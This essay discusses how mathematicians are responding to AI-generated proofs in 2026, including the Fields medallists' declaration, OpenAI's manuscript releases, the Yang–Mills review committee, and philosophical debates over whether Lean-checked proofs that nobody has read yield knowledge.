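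The second declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), came on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Its 25 initial signatories, including Pierre Deligne, Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Terence Tao, had all won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They wrote it in about a week, and Tao regretted that they'd had no time for the kind of consultation that preceded the Leiden text.

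The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields, and that it could speed up real mathematical study. They object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. Solving such a problem used to be a sign that somebody had found new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually taught to students. In their view, companies now announce solutions in such a rush that nobody has isolated the new methods or cited the work they rest on. They warn that the mass production of "true/false" statements "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They don't question whether the proofs are correct, and they don't mention Lean.

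This statement calls on mathematicians, AI companies and society to address the problem urgently. It does not say how, and unlike the Leiden Declaration, it contains no rules for anyone to adopt. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, saw it as a sign of many mathematicians' growing alarm.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) reports over 7,000 signatures after one week, and the total had reached about 8,000 by late September. The concern is therefore widespread, but the share of mathematicians who agree can't be worked out from these totals, since only supporters sign.

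### Those who did not sign

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who had helped score AlphaProof's olympiad solutions, did not sign the letter. He agrees in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) that mathematics faces a crisis. He also agrees that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by listing cubes and taking the differences between them, then the differences of those differences. He made no progress on the theorem, but he understood difference sequences much better when he met them again in class.

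His disagreement is with the medallists' claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Some mathematicians want above all to understand, and solve problems to get there. Others want above all to solve problems, and see understanding as the way to do it. Gowers counts himself among many who don't put understanding first, and he doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. He was also worried that the community might split into hostile camps. (He discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to models but has never paid him.)

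Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, was less conciliatory. He predicted in Proofs and Prompts that the medallists' objections "will not age well", because mathematicians have changed their idea of a valid proof several times before. He expects that groups of mathematicians will have to interpret what AI systems produce, and doesn't see this as a defect.

Other mathematicians think the declarations are too mild. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics and proposes that departments reserve some posts for people who avoid AI and give more weight in promotions to papers written without it. About 150 mathematicians wrote to him after he circulated a first draft in the summer. This led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which more than 100 people launched on 9 September and which had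 about 700 members by the end of the month. Far more people signed the medallists' declaration, but joining an organization takes more commitment than signing a declaration.

### Credit and readability

Complaints about OpenAI's conduct started with Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on related problems for about a year with the help of several AI models. According to Buckmaster's account in The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), they had their key results on the Euler equations and a related system by 15 August, and a first Lean proof a week later. They then began turning the machine's difficult arguments into readable papers. The papers were still unpublished when OpenAI announced its own result on 8 September.

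OpenAI says that its agents started on 1 September, two days before Buckmaster contacted the company. Buckmaster also alleges that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because he worked at Anthropic. The participants' accounts of these conversations differ. Whoever is right, the episode gives other researchers a reason to publish a checked proof before making it readable, since a competitor may publish first if they wait.

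Readers also had trouble with the texts. Over the summer, OpenAI proved a theorem about quantum parallel repetition, which concerns how quickly players' chances shrink when they must win many copies of a game at once. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016, and proving the stronger one was among his favourite open problems. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he is gratified that the new proof starts where his paper stopped. He presumes that it is correct, partly because of the Lean version, but says he'll need time to digest it. He found OpenAI's accompanying document about the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

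Sang-il Oum leads the discrete mathematics group at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science. He told 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, that people without mathematical training increasingly use language models to settle minor problems and write papers they don't understand. He said many of these papers are very awkward to read.

As part of its response to the criticism, OpenAI announced on 21 September that it was working with a new independent panel of nine leading mathematicians (*Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI, 2026). It also said that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians.

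Two weeks later, in October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. It had consulted the advisory group about the release and set up procedures for revising papers and correcting citations. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the results, and statistics on how many problems the model had attempted, which help readers judge its success rate. It promised to improve citations and exposition in future releases, and to fund workshops and conferences where mathematicians could work out what the major results mean.

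These measures did not end the complaints. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, and the average one used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Referees cannot keep up with results produced this way, and Lean could take over only part of their work, since fewer than half of the papers came with Lean code. Tao reposted a call to stop working with the company, according to the Chinese news report on the three withdrawn papers.

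On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, among them a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem in geometry and analysis. This time, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". It had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organize groups to study each result and advise on how to release it. By calling the manuscripts raw data, OpenAI conceded much of what critics had said about readability, but it left most of the explaining to people outside the company.

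### The Yang–Mills committee

One of the three results concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use theories of this type to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together, but nobody had proved that such a theory exists as a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions. The Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problem requires a proof of existence, which OpenAI's result covers, and a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

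The shepherds for this result were Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Gross, the chair, shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in physics for work on this force, and Jaffe co-wrote the official description of the prize problem. The five decided to keep the proof private until they had checked it.

In their second statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, from 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were comparing the definitions and theorem statements in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version with the prose. Other mathematicians had meanwhile begun to press for publication. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the committee hoped to release the Lean proof the following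 week, but that the 1,147 pages of prose would have to wait.

By its fourth statement, on 25 November, the committee had finished reviewing the first submission. A computer had already confirmed that the formal proof was valid, so the committee checked whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. The formal statement was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

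Checking the Yang–Mills proof took most of a month, while checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a day, although both were in Lean. Mathlib already had a vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but the Yang–Mills committee had to decide for itself what would count as the right theory.

Douglas and colleagues also say they held the proof back because they wanted a policy they could apply to anyone, and because they thought readers should receive such a result together with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. The two faults they found support their case for checking first. But nobody else could look for faults while the material was secret. The Leiden Declaration lists openness to independent verification among the basic values of mathematics, and a proof that only five people may examine doesn't meet that standard.

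The committee eventually conceded that a group shouldn't set the rules it applies, and that physicists should first debate the matter openly, preferably through a professional society. Until they do, it will not delay releases, though it still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful and compares it to the few days for which moderators hold a preprint. It published all its remaining OpenAI material the same day, marking each item as unassessed and attaching a note of known problems.

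OpenAI drew criticism in early October for publishing hundreds of papers before experts had checked them. A month later, the experts it had chosen drew criticism for waiting to publish until they had done their checks. The compromise of immediate release with a warning label meets both objections if readers pay attention to the label.

### Mathematicians who check their own papers

Some mathematicians have made Lean part of their ordinary work. Mitchell Taylor studies differential equations and Banach lattices (spaces of functions or similar objects with a notion of order). His only training in Lean was a course that a colleague, Jaume de Dios Pont, taught in Zurich in autumn 2025. He missed several lectures and thinks he was probably the worst student in the class. Still, about ten hours of teaching were enough for him to check later that an AI system had stated his theorems correctly, as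 he recounts in *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026).

In February 2026 de Dios Pont suggested to Taylor that language models might be able to formalize their joint papers. Within a month, two of the papers were in Lean. The code was very poor at first but has improved a great deal, and more than a dozen people in Taylor's research community have now verified papers of their own. One of Taylor's collaborators, Lukas Liehr, had never used Lean before March and has since produced several million lines of code. Another, David Muñoz-Lahoz, maintains a shared library for Banach lattices and teaches others to contribute.

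Taylor uses formal proofs as checkpoints. A paper of over 100 pages on differential equations typically has five or six largely separate parts, which must fit together at the end. An author who knows the finished parts are right can take bigger risks with the next one.

He lets the model write everything when he only wants to know whether a theorem is correct, but guides the definitions and statements himself when he wants to explore how a proof or a field is built. He thinks that people who write code to Mathlib's standard by hand may gain the deepest understanding, because they have to find the best way to state a theorem and the most efficient way to prove it.

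Most of the medallists' complaints don't apply to his experience. The authors already understand their theorem, have written a paper that others can read, and know whom to cite. Nobody needs to read the millions of lines of Lean to learn the argument. His evidence comes from one circle of enthusiasts with access to the best models, but the method doesn't seem specific to their field.

Hales gives a broader reason to welcome machine-checked proofs. He most values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". On this view, mathematicians owe formal proofs to everyone who relies on their theorems, but until recently producing them was rarely practical. As one sign that this has changed, Hales cites Josef Urban's January 2026 report of 130,000 lines of formal topology written in two weeks. The new Mathematics Autoformalization Project,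 led by Jared Lichtman, aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code.

Others are simply glad to have the answers. Kit Yates, a mathematician and broadcaster, writes that Alpöge's understated announcement sent shivers down his spine. Over more than a century, mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and Yates notes that the proof immediately confirms them all. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone being able to read the proof.

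### Journals, tests and prizes

Journal editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet, Scientific American reports. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the IMU's Committee on Publishing, told the magazine that AI can be extremely useful but that "the huge mess around it" was crowding out the benefits. A formal proof could spare referees the search for errors, though not the rest of their work.

Many journals and publishers now have guidelines on disclosing AI use, and most of them agree with the Leiden Declaration on authorship. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose advice many journals follow, has held since 2023 that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. This rule fits a paper that a person wrote with AI help, but it is harder to apply to a proof that no person has followed, because a human author must then take responsibility for an argument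 they couldn't explain.

Weinreich suggests replacing authorship with "co-ownership". Anyone who could show the authoritative understanding of a work that people now expect from an author could claim a share in it, even years after publication. An opaque proof would therefore have no owners until somebody understood it. Journals would have to examine the claimants, which he admits would take an immense amount of time, because explaining one paper in full can fill a graduate course.

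Some mathematicians have tried to measure more than correctness. First Proof, a project led by university mathematicians, began in February 2026 by giving AI systems ten research questions whose answers the organizers had found but not yet published. According to Jiang and colleagues, it evaluates correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Lean checks only correctness, so a system could score well there and still do badly on the other two. Weinreich objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google paid for the tests of their own models. The directors took no money, but the companies' donations funded research grants for the referees.

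Terence Tao's Palomar registry collects results that have a Lean proof. Conflicting counts of how many of OpenAI's October papers Lean had checked show why a common record is useful. Tao has argued that some of the prestige of finding a proof should pass to the people who verify and digest it. Weinreich doubts that anyone will find prestige in checking large numbers of machine-written papers.

Mathlib's reviewers expect short, general proofs that other people can maintain, so a proof can pass every kernel's check and still be unfit for the library. Most of the large AI proofs have stayed in their own repositories. Other communities have built separate libraries, such as the one for Banach lattices, where they can set their own standards.

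The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each Millennium Prize Problem. Under the rules it adopted in 2018, a solution must first appear in a refereed journal of worldwide standing or another outlet the institute approves. The institute considers an award only after at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians worldwide have generally accepted the solution. The rules don't require a Lean certificate, though one would help a solution gain acceptance. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

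The Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem for which the institute has awarded the prize, shows how much the written account can matter. Grigori Perelman posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. His papers were so terse that several teams spent years working out the details and published book-length accounts. The institute awarded him the prize in 2010, and he declined it. Alpöge has released a four-page note and a Lean library for the Riemann hypothesis, so other people may again have to write the detailed account.

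## Can anyone know a theorem from a proof nobody has read?

Number theorists can now cite the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem, although mathematicians are still trying to understand its proof. On 22 November Angela Collier, an astrophysicist and science communicator, satirized this in a post narrated by someone whose AI has solved the problem. The narrator can neither check nor understand the proof, and tells readers that "you cannot check it" either, because it is 250,000 pages long.

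In *When science communicators spread misinformation* (2026), the programmer sunshowers objected that people can check it and have. The 250,000 pages were a prose draft that Alpöge never posted, and the theorem doesn't depend on them. Mathematicians used to check an argument by following it, so they learned that it was valid and understood it at the same time. With Lean, if the logic is sound and a checker applies it correctly, any statement the checker accepts is true, whether or not anyone understands the proof.

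That much is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how anyone knows that both conditions hold, and whether believing a theorem on this basis amounts to mathematical knowledge. Simon Farnsworth, a former colleague of sunshowers, reserves the word "proof" for something people can comprehend and calls a machine-checked file a "certificate". With his terms, we can still ask whether someone who has only the certificate, and no idea why the theorem is true, knows that it is true.

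### Tymoczko and the four-colour theorem

Philosophers took up this question after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of well over a thousand. They then used a computer to show that no such map could contain any of these arrangements, in a calculation too long for a person to follow.

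Three years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer had changed the kind of knowledge mathematicians had. Philosophers call knowledge a priori if it rests on reasoning alone and empirical if it rests on observation. Theorems had been the standard example of a priori knowledge. Tymoczko's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof must be surveyable, which means that a rational person can understand it, review it and verify it as a whole.
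2. Nobody has surveyed the computer's part of the four-colour argument, and nobody is likely to.
3. Mathematicians accept that part because they believe that carefully written programs reliably give true results.
4. This belief is empirical, like a belief that a laboratory instrument works.
5. Knowledge of the four-colour theorem therefore rests partly on experiment.

Tymoczko's complaint, as Tanswell and Berg quote it in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, was that "no mathematician has seen a proof of the 4CT". He did not doubt the theorem itself. Tanswell and Berg also give some evidence for the fourth step. The mathematician Thomas Nicely found errors in his lists of prime numbers, which led him to discover that early Pentium processors made mistakes in division. When Tanswell and Berg were writing, Google's calculator gave 0 as the difference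 between 999,999,999,999,999 and 999,999,999,999,998.

They are less sure that the four-colour cases exceed human patience, because they count only 1,482 arrangements, while the mobile game Candy Crush Saga has over 17,000 levels. Surveying Alpöge's library, or even the 76,000-line version, would take more than patience.

Surveyability had an earlier, slightly different meaning, which Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, traces to Ludwig Wittgenstein. In Wittgenstein's sense, a proof could be long and difficult, but people had to be able to reproduce it and recognise the copy as the same proof. Alpöge's library meets the first half of this requirement, since dozens of people produced the same exported file from it, but they needed a computer to check that their files matched.

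### Long human proofs, memory and reliability

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that many traditional proofs also rest on an empirical assumption. These proofs contain calculations, and a reader who accepts them assumes that somebody did the calculations correctly. Detlefsen and Luker agreed that knowledge of the four-colour theorem is partly empirical, but denied that the computer had introduced anything new.

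The first step of Tymoczko's argument, that every proof must be surveyable, also rules out more than he may have wanted. The classification of finite simple groups combines results from many sources over thousands of pages, and no one person can take it all in. By Tymoczko's standard, mathematicians have never had a proof of the classification, although they cite it all the time.

Tyler Burge attacked the third step of the argument in 1998. Duede and Davey (2025), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain his view through the example of memory. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof needs a lemma, remembers proving it yesterday, and carries on. She relies on yesterday's reasoning, which her memory has preserved, rather than testing her memory and inferring the lemma from its good record. She is entitled to rely on her memory without evidence that it works,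 unless she learns that it is failing.

Burge thought that other people's testimony and computers can also pass on the justification for a theorem in this way. Appel and Haken's program did what they would have done themselves, only faster and without getting tired. On this view, they inferred the theorem from the program's reasoning and did not use the reliability of programs as a premise. A thermometer is different because it does no reasoning that its user could have done instead.

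Appel and Haken had to test their program before they could rely on it. Duede and Davey reply that the tests showed only that the machine was carrying out the intended reasoning, and that the theorem rests on that reasoning. A follower of Tymoczko could fairly answer that this still relies on an experiment, only at an earlier stage.

Reliability can't be all that mathematicians want, however, because they refuse to call some very reliable methods proofs. The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a large number is prime by doing a calculation with a randomly chosen second number. A number that isn't prime passes one round at most a quarter of the time. After 50 independent rounds, the chance that it has passed them all is at most

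```
(1/4)^50  ≈  8 × 10^(−31)
```

An ordinary published proof is far more likely to contain a mistake than a composite number is to pass a randomized primality test 50 times. Mathematicians still don't accept 50 passes as a proof that a number is prime. Kenny Easwaran's explanation, which Tanswell and Berg discuss, is that a proof must be "transferable", meaning that an expert must become convinced just by considering its steps. A record of 50 passes also requires the expert to trust that the test's choices were random.

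A Lean proof counts as a proof rather than probabilistic evidence, at least in principle, because an expert with unlimited time could consider its steps one by one. The Miller–Rabin primality test leaves a small chance that the number isn't prime even when it runs perfectly, but a sound kernel that runs perfectly leaves no chance that the theorem is false, given Lean's logic and axioms. The only remaining risk is an error in the run, just as the only risk when a person reads a proof on paper is an error in the reading.

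### What changed when networks wrote the proofs

Appel and Haken couldn't follow their computer's calculation, but they knew exactly how it worked. Duede and Davey point out that Appel and Haken could in principle have said at any moment which map the computer was checking and what stage it had reached. They call such a program mathematically transparent, meaning that people know the procedure it follows and can see how its code carries that procedure out.

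A trained neural network is not transparent in this way, because nobody can say what method it uses to turn a question into an answer. Burge's defence doesn't cover it, because one can't claim that a network is doing a mathematician's reasoning for her if nobody knows what reasoning it does.

Duede and Davey imagine a network that has learned from examples to tell which graphs can be coloured with four colours. It makes no mistakes in testing, then classifies all 1,834 of the graphs they attribute to Appel and Haken as colourable. A mathematician would then have strong evidence for the four-colour theorem, like the evidence a physicist gets from a long run of successful predictions, but would not have mathematical knowledge of it. If the network instead picked out one graph as a counterexample, and people confirmed by hand that four colours weren't enough for it, they would know that the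 theorem was false, regardless of how they found the graph.

Real discoveries have followed the second pattern. A cap set is a collection of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different points add up to zero modulo 3. In 2023, a search that used a language model found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. The search was opaque, but its result was small enough for mathematicians to verify.

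AI proofs in Lean can break this pattern. The model is as opaque as the one that found the cap set, and its output may be far too long for anyone to check by hand. In 1976 mathematicians at least understood the method, but for the Riemann hypothesis they had neither the method nor a proof they could follow.

### An opaque prover with a transparent checker

Duede and Davey think mathematicians can still have a priori knowledge in such a case. Their argument has four steps:

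1. People are entitled to accept the results of a mathematically transparent program unless they have a reason to doubt it.
2. A proof checker can be such a program. At any moment someone could say, for example, that it is on inference 15,435 and is checking that a standard rule applies there.
3. The checker goes through the stored proof of a statement and finds no error.
4. People are therefore entitled to believe that a correct proof of the statement exists, and so that the statement is true.

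None of these steps involves the program that wrote the proof. The program's opacity matters only if it outputs a theorem without saving a proof, in which case people again have to judge the program by its track record.

Tanswell and Berg disagree. They argue that proofs from language models can never give proper mathematical justification, however reliable the models become, and that checking by computer doesn't solve the problem. Their main argument comes from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. A model learns from finitely many examples, which always fit many different rules. A model that seems to have learned addition may have learned a rule that agrees with addition only until the total passes some enormous number. It might even compute 2 + 2 as 5 on line 1,389 of a proof and as 4 everywhere else. No record of past success can rule this out. People also learn from finitely many examples,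 but they share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely diverge in this way. Tanswell and Berg therefore put a model's proofs in the same class as the Miller–Rabin test.

This is a good reason not to trust a model's unchecked claims, but a weak objection to a proof that a kernel has checked. If a model used its strange rule on line 1,389, the proof would contain a false step, and a correct kernel would reject it. The kernel applies rules that its developers wrote down, not arithmetic learned from examples. The objection is much stronger when a model translates the statement of a theorem into Lean, because the kernel can't check the translation. People had written the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Claude proved it.

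### Is Lean's kernel transparent?

Duede and Davey imagine a checker that applies simple rules of inference, one at a time. Lean's kernel also has to unfold definitions and calculate, and some of the calculations in Alpöge's library are very long. During those calculations, the kernel is more like Appel and Haken's program than a patient reader. It still meets the standard of transparency, since people know which rules it applies and can read its code.

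Few people have read that code, though, and most mathematicians couldn't say what the kernel is doing at a given moment. The kernel is transparent to them only in the sense that somebody else understands it. They could appeal to Burge's point about testimony, but their justification would then depend on Lean's developers as well as on the program.

Transparency also doesn't protect against mistakes. Experts knew the kernel's rules well, but it still accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. Anyone who heard about this had a specific reason to doubt the kernel, so the entitlement in the first step lapsed for them. Lean's developers restored confidence by fixing the faults, searching for more and running other kernels over the same proofs, which mostly gave evidence that certain programs work.

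A mathematician may ordinarily be able to rely on a proof checker without thinking about its reliability, just as she relies on her memory. After the summer of 2026, nobody who followed the news about Lean could do that, so their knowledge of the Riemann hypothesis is at least partly empirical, much as Tymoczko said of the four-colour theorem. This changes only how the knowledge is classified, since people know many things empirically, some with far more certainty than they have about the average published proof.

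### A checker that AI wrote

Claude wrote both con-leche, one of the kernels that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and con-leche's consistency proof. Duede and Davey's argument depends on whether people understand how the checker works, so Claude's authorship doesn't by itself undermine it. People can read con-leche's code as they would any other program.

Those who don't want to read it can apply the argument twice. Lean's official kernel, which people wrote, accepted Claude's proof that con-leche can't accept a contradiction. If the official kernel is transparent, they may believe this theorem without following its proof, and then believe what con-leche accepts. They still have to understand what the theorem states and assume, as de Moura notes, that the set theory behind it is consistent.

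This chain has to end somewhere because, as sunshowers puts it, no checker can verify itself. At present it ends in a kernel that people wrote and can explain. If AI systems had written all the kernels and nobody had studied them, each kernel could still come with a proof of its own consistency that another kernel had accepted, but nobody would understand any program in the chain. Duede and Davey's first step could not be applied to any of them. Mathematicians would have to judge the kernels by their record, as they would judge the network that classifies graphs.

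Claude found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so a weakness shared by several versions of Claude could in theory affect all three. But the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, which have human authors, also accepted the proof, and Michael Rubinstein ran two of these programs separately in Waterloo. A sceptic can therefore disregard con-leche and still have good evidence for the theorem.

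### An appeal to authority

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes theorems that Lean has checked, but he calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority" in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He doesn't think he can know that OpenAI's October results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

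Friedman takes his standard from René Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. Friedman admits that this is too strict for most of life, where people must trust their senses, but mathematicians can apply it because they study abstract objects. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, who considers the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to picture a line crossing the circle three times soon sees why it can't be done. Trying to refute the claim convinces them that it is true and improves their mental picture of lines and circles.

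Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who accepts a claim only when the prover leaves no choice. Teachers play the sceptic with their students, often about claims the teachers already believe. Friedman regards Lean as a mechanical version of the sceptic, and thinks its certificate is a poor substitute for a person's doubts.

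Friedman's standard is coherent, but under it most of what his colleagues would call knowledge is only belief on authority. Hardly anyone has worked through the proof of every theorem they cite, and nobody has worked through the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups.

Personal study is also less dependable than Friedman suggests, especially for AI-written proofs. Tanswell and Berg point out that mathematicians often check a colleague's paper by looking at its overall idea, because they know where people tend to go wrong. A language model can make a mistake in a routine passage that no competent author would get wrong. Readers would have to stay alert on every line, which gets harder as mistakes become rarer. Studying a long AI proof may give Friedman the understanding he wants, but it would still be wise to check the proof in Lean.

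In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Stepan Nesterov (2026), a doctoral student at Stanford University, questions whether mathematicians ever had the certainty they claimed. He starts with David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, in which a proof is a list of formal statements, each either an axiom or a consequence of two earlier statements of the form "A" and "A implies B". Mathematicians adopted this definition and boasted that it set them apart from scientists, who have to trust that somebody did an experiment correctly. Nesterov calls the boast "merely a convenient lie", because he knows of no mathematician who ever tried to publish proofs that strictly followed Hilbert's rules.

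He compares this with the history of computing. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing gave an equally formal definition of a computable function, and programmers have kept to that definition. People accept that a neural network plays chess better than a grandmaster, although nobody can explain the insight it uses by looking at its numbers. They regard a program as something that runs on a computer, whether or not they understand it.

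Hilbert's definition of a proof doesn't require anyone to have read it. Alpöge's library uses a different logic from Hilbert's, but it is much closer to his definition than any journal article is. Mathematicians who feel that the library isn't really a proof must mean something by "proof" that their official definition leaves out.

### Running the check again

Friedman is right that a mathematician who hears that a proof passed Lean's check and believes it is trusting other people. But this differs from ordinary trust in an expert, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. The referees of the Kepler conjecture proof reported that they were 99% certain, but nobody could repeat their years of reading to see whether it led to the same conclusion.

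Sutherland's instructions for the Riemann hypothesis start with a download of 7.7 gigabytes. Users can check the file by comparing its hash, a short code computed from the whole file, with the one on his page. They don't need to compile any of Alpöge's files. The quickest method is to build con-leche, which takes about two minutes, and run it on the proof. The run needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, which few laptops have, but many university departments have machines that can handle it.

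Someone who does so no longer has to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Sutherland to report the result honestly. She still has to trust whoever wrote the checker, but she can rely on that person less by also running a checker that somebody else wrote in another programming language. Tanswell and Berg quote Kevin Buzzard's remark about computer proofs that "you can choose your level of paranoia". A second human expert is a weaker safeguard than a second checker, since experts tend to have the same training and the second may have heard the first one's opinion.

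Most number theorists will never run any of these programs and will rely on reports from people who have. But publishing a false report would be a large risk, because strangers could expose it within hours.

Scientists also repeat experiments on other equipment, so defending Lean this way concedes something to Tymoczko. Secco and Pereira (2017) examine how Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments entered the four-colour debate, and conclude that it can dissolve some of the supposed problems. The distinction helps here too. If two runs of an experiment disagree, the thing under study may vary, but if two runs of one kernel on the same file disagreed, everyone would conclude that a machine had failed, not that the theorem was only sometimes true. The runs are evidence about whether a calculation was done correctly, rather than observations of the mathematical objects the theorem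 describes.

### Citing the classification and citing the Riemann hypothesis

Suppose a number theorist uses two theorems in a paper. She cites the classification of finite simple groups to limit the possible symmetries among the roots of an equation, and she cites the Riemann hypothesis to estimate how many primes lie in some range. She has read neither proof. (For the classification she relies on the human proof, since Axiom's formal version still needs a careful check of its definitions.)

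| She relies on | Classification, human proof | Riemann hypothesis, Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| For the statement | Specialists in group theory | Experts who vetted Mathlib's definition |
| For the steps | Authors and readers who each know a part | Several kernels and the people who ran them |
| For protection against mistakes | Decades of use by specialists | Kernels by different authors, on different computers |
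| To repeat the check | People with years of training | A large computer |
| To repair a fault | People who understand the argument | So far, mostly AI systems |

The mathematicians who worked on the classification believe that their proof contains many errors. Simple arithmetic shows why they can believe this while being confident of every page. If a proof has 10,000 pages and each has a 99.9% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are correct is:

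```
0.999^10,000  ≈  0.000045
```

That is about 1 in 22,000, and we should expect around ten faulty pages. Specialists trust the theorem because they think the errors are "fixable", meaning experts could easily correct them without substantial new mathematics, and because they think somebody would have noticed a serious error by now. Their record on this is mixed. In the early 1980s, specialists announced that the proof was complete, but one large case was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed this gap only in 2004, in a work of more than 1,000 pages.

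Length is much less of a problem for a Lean proof. If con-leche works correctly, everything it accepted in the exported proof is right. The risk of error doesn't build up from page to page, because one program applies the same rules throughout. A longer proof can exercise more of the kernel's code, and so may be more likely to hit a bug, but the number theorist has no reason to expect ten errors, or even one. She has better grounds for believing that the Riemann hypothesis is true than that the classification is.

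If the formal proof did have a fault, it could be much worse than an error in the classification. An error in the classification would probably affect one group or one family of groups, and many papers that cite the theorem would still hold. A soundness bug can make any statement provable, so a proof that depended on one might contain nothing usable. The number theorist would learn quickly whether her theorem was affected, because people could run corrected kernels on the same file within a day. If the file failed, she could ask an AI system for another proof, but few people could tell her whether the old one had been nearly right. Specialists might need years to check whether an error in the classification affected a theorem, but they would know where to start.

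## Does a correct but unreadable proof advance mathematics?

A number theorist who cites the Riemann hypothesis can be confident that it is true, but she probably can't tell her students why. Kevin Buzzard said in November, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Some mathematicians think that a theorem no one can explain has added little to their subject. Others think that knowing it is true is already a large gain, or that the gain will come when people have worked out the ideas in the proof.

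### Understanding as the aim

William Thurston, a topologist who won the Fields Medal in 1982, made the best-known case that the aim of mathematics is understanding. He argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians succeed if they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that the number of theorems they prove doesn't measure their success.

Thurston described people new to computers who print a table of the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want it. He thought the four-colour theorem had caused controversy for a similar reason. Most people didn't doubt that the theorem was true, but they also wanted to understand a proof.

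When William Thurston read a paper in his own field, he looked for the idea between the lines. Once he had found it, he often felt he could write out the details more easily than he could decipher the author's version. He compared those details to a new toaster's 16-page manual, which someone who already understands toasters may never open. A Lean library spells out every detail of an argument, and a reader may have to go through many of them to find the idea.

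*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget what prompted it. Thurston was answering Frank Quinn and Arthur Jaffe, who later served on the committee that assessed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. The two had criticized mathematicians who announce bold results without complete proofs, and one of their examples was Thurston's geometrization theorem, about the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they complained that he had steered the discussion away from reliability and the written record.

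Thurston was therefore defending ideas that had spread before anyone had a full written proof, which is the reverse of the present situation. He thought formalizing mathematics was worthwhile, but that formal proofs were out of reach and "mostly irrelevant" for the time being. He also thought careful thinking about ideas made theorems more reliable than formal documents did. That part of the essay is out of date. His view of what mathematics is for doesn't depend on it, because someone can be certain that a theorem is true and still want to know why. But Gowers's reply to the Fields medallists, that many mathematicians want above all to solve problems, applies to Thurston as well.

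### Tao's five stages

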